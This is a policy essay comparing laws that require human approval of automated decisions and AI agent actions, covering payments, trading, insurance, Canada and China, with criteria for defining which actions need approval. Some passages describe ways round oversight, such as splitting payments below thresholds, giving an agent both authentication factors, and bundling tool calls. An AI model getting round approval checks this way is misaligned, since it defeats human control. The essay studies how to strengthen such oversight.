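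Colorado's new law applies when automated technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

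DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the old law's focus on high-risk systems with the new law's focus on decisions. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the 2024 law defined a high-risk system largely by whether it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. The bigger change is that companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review as the new law's main concerns.

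Human review in Colorado appears to be a remedy after an adverse outcome. The 2024 law also gave consumers an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Neither version is a good model for overseeing irreversible actions.

The Colorado trigger has one advantage over the EU and UK tests. "Materially influence" is a lower threshold than "solely automated", so a firm probably can't avoid the law by having a recruiter look at each ranking before following it. The recruiter's involvement may improve the decision, but the applicant keeps the rights to notice and review. The law therefore avoids some disputes about whether a reviewer had a real role in the decision, though companies will presumably dispute what counts as material influence instead.

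### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy regulations apply to businesses that use automated decision-making technology "to make a significant decision concerning a consumer", as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025). The technology must process personal information and replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Significant decisions provide or deny things like loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare.

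Human review takes a decision outside this definition only if the reviewer meets three conditions. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Review by a manager who cannot overrule the software, or who looks only at its score, is therefore not enough.

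These conditions are more concrete than "meaningful human involvement" in the UK statute, and a firm could quite easily turn them into training and a checklist. But they don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on each case. The recruiter with 60 rejections to process before lunch could easily satisfy the first and third conditions, and the dispute would be about whether anyone can "analyse" an application in a minute or two.

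California lets businesses make decisions without human involvement, but they must tell consumers how the technology works before using it on them and generally let them opt out. Someone who opts out gets a different process before the decision is made, which is stronger protection than a right of appeal, at least for people who read the notice. However, a business need not offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Secure Privacy's *CPRA ADMT Regulations 2026* stresses that this reviewer's authority must be real. Some hiring tools are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

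According to Secure Privacy, the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, mainly those with large revenues or large amounts of personal data, so the 80-person firm might be exempt. Even a covered firm could let an agent send the rejection email without approval if the firm met the other conditions.

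### A clinician for denials only

Another California law, SB 1120, requires human involvement before a decision, but only if the decision goes against the patient. In force since 1 January 2025, it applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

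If a doctor requests a knee scan and the software finds that the request meets the plan's criteria, the plan can approve it at once. If the software finds that it doesn't, a clinician must review the case and decide before the patient can receive a denial. The law is better read as requiring a clinician only for denials, delays and modifications, since its prohibition on software covers only those decisions. One sentence, read alone, reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, including approvals, but it refers back to an older provision about who may deny or modify a request.

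Requiring clinicians to approve only denials makes sense here because the two errors have very different consequences. If the software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money and has a strong reason to fix the software. If it wrongly denies one, the patient may go without treatment, and the insurer saves money. Clinicians also review far fewer cases than if they had to approve every decision, which should leave more time for each.

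California's SB 1120 should prevent clinicians from denying claims without meaningful review, but it may not. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 specifies what the clinician must consider, which would be hard to do in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum review time and relies on regulators to notice cursory reviews.

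The ban on delay is also useful because an approval rule normally gives the company a reason to leave difficult cases in a queue, and waiting can harm a patient as much as a refusal. A law on agents would need a similar rule for actions where delay causes harm, such as paying a freelancer or restoring access to an account.

SB 1120 is a decision-based rule that comes close to an action-based one, because the duty arises when an insurer is about to issue a particular kind of refusal. The same approach works wherever one outcome is clearly worse for the person concerned. For example, a firm could let its agent keep accounts open but not close them. The approach is harder to apply to supplier payments, where both paying the wrong company and failing to pay the right one can be costly. It is imperfect even for recruitment, because giving one applicant the last interview slot denies it to another.

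### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the nearest precedent for tiers. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the federal government, issued it in 2019. The directive binds federal departments but not private companies. A bill that would have regulated AI in the private sector lapsed in January 2025.

The directive applies when a department uses an automated system to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to such a decision. It defines such a system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A system therefore remains covered even if an official is in charge of the outcome, whereas under Article 22 the official's role could take it outside the rule. A 2023 revision extended the rules beyond services for the public to include internal matters such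 as hiring. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with a further revision made in June 2025.

Before launching a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with about 100 questions. The result places the system at one of four levels. The directive describes each level by how much the decision affects things such as people's rights, health and economic interests, and by how reversible and lasting the effects usually are.

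| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Only a person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Only a person |

A system can decide without direct human involvement at Level II and below, but at Level III and above the department must build defined points of human involvement into the process, and a person must make the final decision. This is prior approval, required whether or not the client asks for it. At every level, clients must also have a way to challenge a decision afterwards.

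Levels III and IV have the same rule on final decisions, but a department's most senior official must approve a Level III system before it operates, while the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system. Other duties, such as expert review and staff training, also increase with the level.

Reversibility has less influence on the level than the table suggests. Each answer in the questionnaire about risk adds points, and the level depends on the total as a share of the maximum, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. One question covers whether the effects are reversible and another covers how long they last, but the rest are about matters such as the data, the algorithm and the people affected. A decision with irreversible effects can therefore be rated Level II if the project scores low on the other questions.

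A department can also lower its risk score by taking precautions. If it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the assessment reduces the score by 15%. A system that scored 55% would drop below the 50% line and move from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Letting a person override the system earns mitigation points. This is a serious flaw in a scheme intended to control irreversible harm, because the power to override can help remove the requirement for human approval but may be useless once an irreversible decision has taken effect.

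The levels also set only a minimum. Canada's immigration department uses software that can confirm that a routine visitor visa application meets the eligibility criteria, but it leaves every refusal to an officer. Like California's rule for insurers, this reserves human review for decisions that hurt the applicant.

### Grading actions instead of types of decision

The directive shows that a government can set graded duties, use reversibility as one of the criteria, and require human involvement at the upper levels. But it grades types of decision, such as whether to grant a benefit, and treats every decision of the same type alike. If a federal department used the office agent, the directive would apply to the rejection of a job applicant but not to the supplier payment or the deletion, since neither of those is an administrative decision about a client.

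If the directive graded individual actions, each one would have to be classified while the agent works. Officials can spend weeks answering a hundred questions about a new benefits system, but not before each deletion. Software would have to assign the level instantly, using facts it can check, such as the amount of a payment or whether a backup exists. Many of the directive's questions, including those about consulting affected groups, would make no sense for a single action.

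Grading by action would match the level of oversight more closely to the stakes. An agent might use the same command to delete a duplicate file and the only copy of a customer archive. Grading by type puts both deletions at the same level, so either a reviewer has to approve thousands of harmless deletions or the disastrous one goes through unreviewed. Grading by action would let the first deletion proceed and hold the second for review, leaving the reviewer with far fewer requests.

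The scoring would also need to change. Adding up points is reasonable for judging a whole programme, where a department has many risks to compare. For a single action, a good score on data quality should not offset a result that nobody can undo. A serious loss that cannot be reversed would have to be enough to put an action in the top level.

Assessing actions only one at a time would miss some harms that are visible only across many cases. Suppose a system delays applications from one region by a few days each. No single delay would reach Level III, but the department might find the pattern when it assessed the programme as a whole. An assessment like Canada's would therefore still be needed before launch. It would also have to cover the rules that sort the actions, since a mistake in them could send thousands of grave actions through without anyone seeing them.

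## Laws that already require a person to approve a particular act

EU payment law often requires someone to approve the €40,000 payment before it leaves the firm's account, which none of the laws discussed so far clearly does. Starting an electronic payment triggers the requirement, whatever class of software sent the instruction. EU rules on algorithmic trading work similarly, as does US policy on nuclear weapons, though more loosely. Rules written specifically for AI agents are much less definite.

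### Strong customer authentication

Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a bank or other payment provider must apply strong customer authentication when a payer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that could lead to payment fraud. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details and has applied since September 2019. The payer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

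Authenticating the payer produces a code that the bank accepts only once. For online payments, Article 5 also requires dynamic linking, which means that the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. If a finance manager approves €4,000 for a stationery supplier, an AI agent cannot use that code to send €40,000 or to pay somebody else.

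The bank must obtain a person's approval for the individual payment before making it. Because the bank also controls the account, an agent that ignores its instructions still cannot make the payment without a valid code.

However, authentication is meant to prevent fraud, so the bank checks only that the payer agreed to the payment, not whether it makes sense. If the agent misreads an invoice and the finance manager taps "confirm" without opening the invoice, the authentication is still valid.

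### Payments that can go through without authentication

Chapter III of the regulation lists cases in which the bank can skip authentication. Most of these exemptions are optional, so a cautious bank can still ask for a code.

The requirements are lighter for viewing an account than for making a payment. A customer can check a balance or the last 90 days of transactions without full authentication, except the first time and again after 180 days.

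An online payment of up to €30 is exempt from authentication if the payer's earlier online payments since the last authentication total no more than €100, or if there have been no more than five of them. On a literal reading, an agent buying €25 items could make five purchases under the €100 limit, or six under the five-payment limit, before somebody had to authenticate the next one. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 for each payment, and either €150 in total or five payments.

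These cumulative limits are a crude but useful way to handle small actions that add up. The bank keeps count, so nobody has to notice a pattern. One weakness is that any authentication appears to restart the count, even one for an unrelated payment.

Article 18 lets banks with low fraud rates exempt larger payments. For credit transfers, the ceiling is €100 if the bank's fraud rate is at most 0.015%, €250 if it is at most 0.01%, and €500 if it is at most 0.005%, or €5 of fraud in every €100,000 sent. Card payments have the same ceilings but higher fraud limits of 0.13%, 0.06% and 0.01%, respectively.

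The bank must also analyse each payment in real time and find none of six warning signs, which include abnormal spending, malware, and unusual information about the payer's device or software. It must combine several risk factors, such as the customer's past spending, into a score for each transaction. Auditors check the method and the reported fraud rates every year. EU law therefore already relies on software to decide whether a person has to approve each payment. An agent might fail these checks more often than a human customer, since it may buy at odd hours and from an unfamiliar device.

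A bank whose fraud rate exceeds the permitted rate for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption for the affected payments. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below that rate. This resembles the Singapore Consensus's proposal to relax approval as an agent proves reliable, except that the exemption depends on the bank's track record rather than the agent's. The rate also counts only unauthorised or fraudulent payments, so an agent could probably keep paying honest suppliers twice without affecting it.

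### The €40,000 invoice

The invoice is 80 times the highest of these ceilings, so neither the small-payment exemption nor the low-fraud exemption can apply. But the regulation has other exemptions with no ceiling.

| Exemption | Upper limit | Main condition | Does the invoice qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small online payment (Article 16) | €30 | Earlier payments total no more than €100, or number no more than five | No |
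| Low-risk payment (Article 18) | €100, €250 or €500 | Low fraud rate and no warning signs | No |
| Trusted payee (Article 13) | None | The payer has already put the payee on a list held by the bank | Yes, if the supplier is on the list |
| Recurring payment (Article 14) | None | Same amount and same payee as an earlier, authenticated payment in the series | Only if it repeats an identical payment |
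| Transfer between own accounts (Article 15) | None | Same owner and same bank | No |
| Corporate payment process (Article 17) | None | A dedicated business channel that the authorities consider secure enough | Yes, if the firm uses one |

If the agent pays through the firm's ordinary online bank account and the supplier isn't on the trusted list, a person has to authenticate the payment.

If the supplier is on the list, the bank can let the payment through. Creating or changing the list requires strong authentication, which protects well against an outsider who tricks the agent into paying a new account. It protects much less against a wrong amount, because the list covers suppliers, not amounts. The bank must still monitor payments for fraud and consider their size, so it might stop a €40,000 payment to a supplier that normally receives €400. But the exemption doesn't require it to ask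 the firm first.

The corporate exemption is broader. It covers companies and other legal persons that pay through dedicated processes or protocols that banks do not offer to consumers, such as a direct link that sends payment files from a company's accounting system to its bank. The national authority must be satisfied that the process is at least as secure as the directive requires. A process can qualify by very reliably identifying the company that sent the file, even if nobody at the company reviewed it.

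A €600 payment to a new supplier from an ordinary online account needs authentication, but a €40,000 payment through a corporate channel may be exempt. The exemption made sense when the company's own staff prepared and signed off the payment file. If an agent now prepares and sends the file, the exemption relies on an internal approval procedure that may no longer exist.

### Whether an agent can authenticate for the firm

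A vendor might try to avoid the interruption by giving the agent the password and the signing key. The regulation doesn't expressly say that a human must complete each authentication, and the "payer" can be a company. The payer needs only two of the three kinds of proof, so software's lack of a fingerprint wouldn't by itself prevent this.

The best argument against this is Article 9, which requires the elements to be independent, so that a breach of one does not make the others unreliable. If the agent holds both the password and the key, anyone who hijacks the agent gets both. The bank must also make the payer "aware" of the amount and payee, and link the code to what the payer agreed. The firm could reply that it knows whatever its agent knows. That reply seems weak because it would turn a rule designed to get the payer's agreement into an exchange between two computers, but the text does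 not explicitly rule it out.

A bank may also be unable to tell who completed the authentication. Lawfare reports that banks in China could not distinguish the actions of the agent on the Doubao phone from those of its user, which created openings for fraud. The shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and WeChat all blocked the phone, and WeChat said that it had triggered high-risk security controls. A European bank would face the same technical problem, even though the phone's defenders may be partly right to dismiss such concerns as commercial rivalry. The bank can exempt or refuse a payment on the ground that an agent made it only if it knows that an agent was involved.

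### Standing mandates

The firm might instead authenticate once and tell the agent to pay every genuine invoice from then on. This mandate may well be valid consent, because under the directive a payer can consent to a series of payments in whatever form it has agreed with the bank. But it doesn't satisfy the authentication rules. The bank accepts each code only once, and the code has to match a particular amount and payee, while the firm doesn't yet know the amounts of future invoices when it signs the mandate.

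The regulation does allow some narrower arrangements:

- If the firm pays the same rent to the same landlord each month, it authenticates the first payment and the bank can let the agent make the rest. A bill that varies with usage doesn't qualify.
- If the firm puts its regular suppliers on the trusted list, the agent can pay them varying amounts, provided the bank agrees to use the exemption.
- If the firm consents to a batch of payments, one code can cover all of them. The code must be specific to the total and to the specified payees.

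The batch rule helps with the forty €1,000 payments that looked harmless one at a time, because the person approving them sees the €40,000 total. But the code is specific to the total and the payees, and need not be specific to each payee's share. An agent could therefore move €10,000 from one listed supplier to another without changing either. A bank could close this gap by making the code specific to the individual amounts as well.

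Strong customer authentication is still required when a customer uses a payment initiation service, a licensed company that places payment orders from the customer's bank account. The bank must let the company rely on the bank's authentication procedures, but the customer has to complete them. Giving an agent a mandate such as "pay any invoice below €50,000 that matches a purchase order" is not in itself strong customer authentication, so the mandate works only where one of the exemptions covers the payment.

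### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing much of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in November 2025, and *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council then adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. This was the Council's first reading, so the text returns to Parliament before it can become law.

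According to Finologee, a company that sells software to banks, the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies generally 21 months after that. Even if the EU publishes it in December 2026, banks will not have to follow most of it until the autumn of 2028. The existing authentication rules apply in the meantime.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the new rules specify more precisely when a bank must apply authentication and treat merchant-initiated transactions more clearly. The seller starts these payments, such as a monthly charge to a saved card. They matter for agents because the current trigger for authentication is a payment started by the payer. An agent that signs a business up for a subscription could commit it to a long series of charges when the business authenticates only the first.

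### Blocked orders in algorithmic trading

For decades, investment firms have used software that acts faster than people can follow. Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade this way to check orders automatically before they reach the market. EU law doesn't require a trader to approve each order, which would make algorithmic trading pointless. Firms must set price limits and automatically block or cancel orders outside them. They must also limit the value and volume of a single order, to keep unusually large orders out of the order book, and the number of messages their systems send.

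If the firm still wants to submit a blocked order, the risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. The firm can do this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

This is approval by exception. Suppose a firm caps orders at €5 million and its algorithm tries to buy €50 million of shares because of a misplaced zero. That order doesn't go through unless a person approves it, while the thousands of ordinary orders that day go through without anybody seeing them. Payment law has the opposite default, and a person has to authenticate every payment that doesn't fit an exemption. Approval by exception works better for an agent that takes many actions, because the approver gets few requests and has a reason to take each one seriously.

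The rule's weakness is that investment firms set their own limits. The regulation refers to orders of an "uncommonly large" value or size but gives no figure in euros, so a firm can set a limit so high that it rarely stops an order. A fixed figure would be hard to justify, though, because a €5 million order is routine for a large bank but would ruin a small broker.

Article 15 also requires a trading system to switch off after it has executed the same strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Like the five-payment rule for small purchases, this rule requires a person to step in again after a series of actions that each looked fine.

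A firm block is also better than a warning that people can click through. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it. A human was in the loop for the rest, but the trader could dismiss a pop-up without scrolling through all the alerts, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, who apply their own retained version of the EU rules, fined the business about £62 million in 2024.

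Article 12 of the European Commission's trading rules also requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm can withdraw some orders and leave others in place, which is more precise than a single stop button, but it cannot cancel orders that have already been filled.

The regulation uses both mechanisms. In its recital on risk controls, the European Commission calls for checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading and further checks afterwards, reasoning that different risks need different controls. The regulation applies to investment firms whether they trade with a modern AI agent or with simple formulas. The 80-person firm isn't an investment firm, so the regulation doesn't cover its office agent or a mistaken order for €40,000 of paper.

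### Nuclear weapons

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, covers AI and nuclear weapons. *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, describes the section as setting a US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, which include "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

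The trigger is an act, regardless of how the AI system is classified. But the section is weaker than a rule such as Article 5 of the payment regulation. The section's heading is "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a statement of opinion, and it declares a policy without creating an approval procedure or a penalty. The procedure for using nuclear weapons is elsewhere, mostly in classified military orders.

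Encode, a campaign group that helped Congress develop the section, is more enthusiastic. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, it says the section ensures that final authorisation stays under human control. It also notes that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. A President could therefore make the final decision personally while relying on an AI system's judgement that missiles were on their way. With a few minutes to decide, the President may find it much harder than the radiologists did to avoid deferring to the AI.

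The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023), requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. The officials therefore approve a weapon system rather than each attack it carries out.

### China's rules for AI agents

Each rule above is either technology-neutral or limited to a single extreme case. A clearer example of an action-based trigger would be a binding law that listed actions by AI agents and required a person to approve each one. China has come closest to writing such a law, but its documents of 2025 and 2026 do not fully meet this description.

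On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a policy document on AI agents. Item 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divides decisions into those reserved for users, those that need a user's authorisation, and those an agent may take alone. Users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them, and agents must not exceed their authorisation.

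This looks a lot like action-tiered approval, but the document doesn't assign any action to any of the three groups. Geopolitechs asks in its commentary whether an agent can make payments, delete files or email customers, and the document has no answer. Someone still has to decide which actions belong in each group, presumably regulators, standards bodies or the companies themselves.

The document is also not written like a binding rule. It describes what the authorities will study, develop and improve, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines". Item 11 also grades agents by their field of use. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and recalls. Item 11 leaves lower-risk fields, including office work, mainly to self-assessment,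 platforms and industry self-regulation. The office agent would therefore be lightly regulated as a product, even though it can delete an archive.

China is more specific about payments. On 24 August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China, an industry body supervised by the central bank, published a pact on payments by agents. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026), members must define what the agent may do, verify the user's identity and intention to pay, and use tiered controls such as transaction limits. Verifying intention goes further than confirming identity because members must check that the user wanted the particular purchase. They must also file with the association before launching agent payment services.

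According to an official quoted in the Xinhua report *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (李, 2026), this filing applies before agents start payments on their own initiative. Members must then test the service and provide human support, risk monitoring and a way to roll back. Consumers must have an easy way to turn the agent off.

The pact is self-regulation, and the published accounts don't specify an amount above which a person must approve a payment. A bank could apparently comply by setting a limit and refusing any larger payment, without giving anyone the option to approve it. Four days later, Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the financial sector to agree on unified rules and standards, which suggests that the pact had not settled the matter. There may also be little to regulate yet. An analyst quoted by Yicai Global says that most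 applications still only assist with transactions and that payments started by agents are at an early stage.

Other Chinese rules require approval for a use of AI rather than for each action. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that financial regulators require a risk control committee to approve high-risk uses of AI. A committee would approve a bank's use of AI for lending, much as the Pentagon approves a weapon, but would not review each loan. The China Software Industry Association has also issued a standard on the security of agents' actions, *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), but association standards of this kind are voluntary.

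None of the AI laws described earlier, from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and South Korea, contains a binding list of agent actions that need approval. Another US state or country may have one, since many legislatures are now active on AI. The strictest approval rule that already applies to one of the office agent's ordinary business tasks is a 2018 banking regulation.

### A defined act, a threshold and an approver

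The rules that work best specify which acts need a person's approval. A computer can recognise acts such as starting a payment or submitting an order without judging anyone's motives, because they are discrete and leave a record. The same is true of acting on a face match under the AI Act's two-person rule, or issuing an insurance denial in California. A "significant action" would be much harder for a computer to recognise.

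When an act is usually harmless, the rule also needs a measurable threshold. Payment law uses a sum of money or a number of earlier payments, and trading rules use the firm's own limit. The nuclear policy has no threshold because every use of a nuclear weapon is serious.

Each rule also specifies who can agree: the payer, a designated individual at the investment firm, or the President. The payment rule is the loosest when the payer is a company, because the company chooses which employee approves. It could choose a junior clerk who never sees the contracts. The trading rule is better on this point, because the risk function checks a blocked order before the designated individual authorises it.

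Payments also have a safeguard that would be difficult to copy elsewhere, because a bank sits between the firm and the supplier. The bank has its own legal duty to ask for the code and can refuse to move the money. When the agent deletes the customer archive from the firm's own server, no outside company is in a position to stop it. The firm or its vendor has to build any pause into the storage system or the agent's software.

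## How a law could define the actions that need approval

Payment law and trading rules each deal with one kind of act. A law for AI agents in general would need either a list of the acts that require approval or criteria for identifying them. Software can apply a list more easily, but a list misses any act its drafters did not think of. Criteria can cover new acts, but somebody has to judge whether each act meets them.

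*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) combines the two. It lists twelve classes of action, including reading data, writing internal notes, contacting customers, placing a hold on an account and creating other agents, and grades them by reversibility and consequence. A legislature could borrow such a list, but it would still have to decide what makes one action more serious than another. The main possible criteria are reversibility, the size of the loss, the effect on third parties, access to sensitive data, and whether the action legally binds the firm.

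### Reversibility

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, if anyone can undo a mistaken edit, the mistake wastes a few minutes.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tool calls into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

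- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever is acting can put that state back without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The rejection email does not meet the third condition. A recruiter can send a correction ten minutes later, but the applicant may already have read the first message and accepted another job. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, and they suggest that an agent never take an R4 action on its own. This policy would delay even trivial messages, as the AEPD's list of checkpoints would, and they accept that assessing reversibility does not replace assessing severity.

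*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, includes a pair of scenarios in which an agent either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The tool calls differ in one argument, but the permanent deletion can be reversed only if a backup exists. A statute that listed "deleting files" would cover both actions, so it would do better to refer to destroying a record when no recoverable copy exists.

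Someone then has to confirm that a copy exists before the agent deletes anything. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a saved copy can move an action into a milder class only if the system confirms the copy beforehand. This rule would work well in a law because the firm would have to prove that the deletion was safe. The copy must also be somewhere the agent can't delete it, since PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. Even then, a backup may not reverse everything. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests where someone had edited a file after the agent, restoring the whole earlier version erased that person's work.

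A law that used the word "irreversible" without defining it would cause many disputes. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions, the ratings matched the project's draft register for only 75 of them and were stricter for 67. This review by one co-author does not measure how often independent experts would disagree, but some of the differences were over questions that a statute would also have to settle, such as who must be able to carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

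### Loss, third parties and sensitive data

The size of the loss is a convenient criterion for payments because software can read the amount, although the amount can differ from the loss. If an agent pays an honest supplier €40,000 twice, the supplier will probably return the second payment. If it cancels the €15 renewal of the firm's domain name, the firm could lose its website and email. Deleting the customer archive has no stated price, and the loss may become clear only when somebody needs the records. A sum of money therefore suits payments and orders, while other actions need their own measure, such as the number of records an agent is about to delete.

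Almost everything a business does affects someone outside it, so a criterion based on third parties has to be limited to adverse effects. Software might use a simple proxy for these, such as whether the action reaches an outside system. IMDA counts access to external systems among the factors that make an agent's errors more severe. But closing a customer's account can harm the customer even if it only changes one field in the firm's own database. An action may also harm someone it doesn't directly involve, as when an agent brings one customer's delivery forward and delays another's by a week. A law could avoid some of this difficulty by naming adverse acts, such as closing an account or refusing a refund, instead of requiring software to predict who will be harmed.

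Access to sensitive data is a weaker trigger by itself, because an agent that needed approval every time it opened a customer's file would be useless for customer service. The danger arises when the agent sends or publishes what it has read, which is why the "rule of 2" treats access as only one of three factors. Suppose the agent reads that a customer is recovering from surgery and asks a courier to wait longer at the door. The message discloses nothing about the customer's health, but it would if the agent explained why the customer needed more time. To tell the two messages apart, software has to compare the text with what the agent read earlier.

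### Acts that bind the firm

Some actions are serious because they commit the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a contract or sale does. It recommends approval for "actions that may trigger liability".

Software may handle an email that reads "Agreed, please send 500" like any other, but in most legal systems it can conclude a contract if it answers a definite offer. Whether it binds the firm may depend on the earlier correspondence and on how much authority the agent appeared to have, neither of which is visible in the tool call. Accepting the terms of a free program also binds the firm, but this rarely matters. The firm can also become bound through an omission, which no action-based trigger can catch. For example, if the agent fails to cancel a subscription before the deadline, the contract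 may renew for another year.

A law could require approval for binding acts that have a recognisable form, such as electronic signatures and purchase orders above a set value. This definition would not cover informal agreements made by email. A firm could deal with many of those by telling its suppliers that its AI agent has no authority to agree to anything.

### Actions that nobody listed

Whatever criteria a legislature chooses, agents will do things that fit none of its categories. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those known to be low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. Waghmare and Sufi similarly treat any unrecognised tool call as irreversible. This default is safer, but it can produce many requests for approval. According to the framework, coarse categories delay safe actions,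 while very fine ones make the classifier burdensome to maintain.

Better categories do not necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs by agents using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their scheme would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a crude rule that distinguished only between reading and writing. A legislature that wants to interrupt people less often would need a higher threshold for requiring approval than "not easily reversed".

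### Tool call, task or transaction

A law also has to define what counts as one action. The tool call is the easiest unit for software to recognise, but how much one call does depends on how the vendor wrote the product. One agent may need four calls to pay an invoice, while another may delete 10,000 records in one call that runs a script. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* accepts that the implementer chooses what counts as a step, and warns that a script run as one step can hide violations. If the law required approval for each tool call, a vendor could reduce the number of approvals by making each call do more.

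A whole task, such as "clear this month's invoices", is too large a unit for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. The plan to pay a supplier may be right, but the agent could still enter the wrong account number later.

A better unit is the transaction, meaning the change that the action causes in the outside world: money moves to a payee, a record is deleted, or a message reaches its recipient. The transaction stays the same however the vendor arranges the software. This definition doesn't settle whether an email to 500 customers is one transaction or 500. A sensible rule would let one approval cover a batch, as payment law does, if the approver can see the content, the total and the list of recipients.

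Nannini and colleagues propose that while an action awaits approval, the software should suspend only the steps that depend on it and let the others continue. The office agent could go on reconciling accounts while the €40,000 payment is on hold. Once somebody has decided, the software would check the dependent steps again before running them, since the facts may have changed.

### Splitting

If a law requires approval only for payments above a fixed amount, somebody can avoid it by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes an attack in which somebody makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within half an hour. Each is below the $5,000 limit at which a second approval is required, so a fixed rule allows all five, for a total of $24,000.

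Splitting can happen without bad intent. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent buys three items at $90 each. Each purchase is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second, and checking each purchase separately cannot detect this.

The usual answer is a cumulative limit. If payments to the same supplier within a week count together, the first €8,000 payment goes through, but the second brings the total to €16,000 and needs a person's approval. An agent could still pay €8,000 every eight days, so a longer period is also necessary. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, combines a cap on each payment with rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. It reserves the amount in every total as soon as it approves a request, so that two simultaneous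 requests can't both pass against the same remaining balance.

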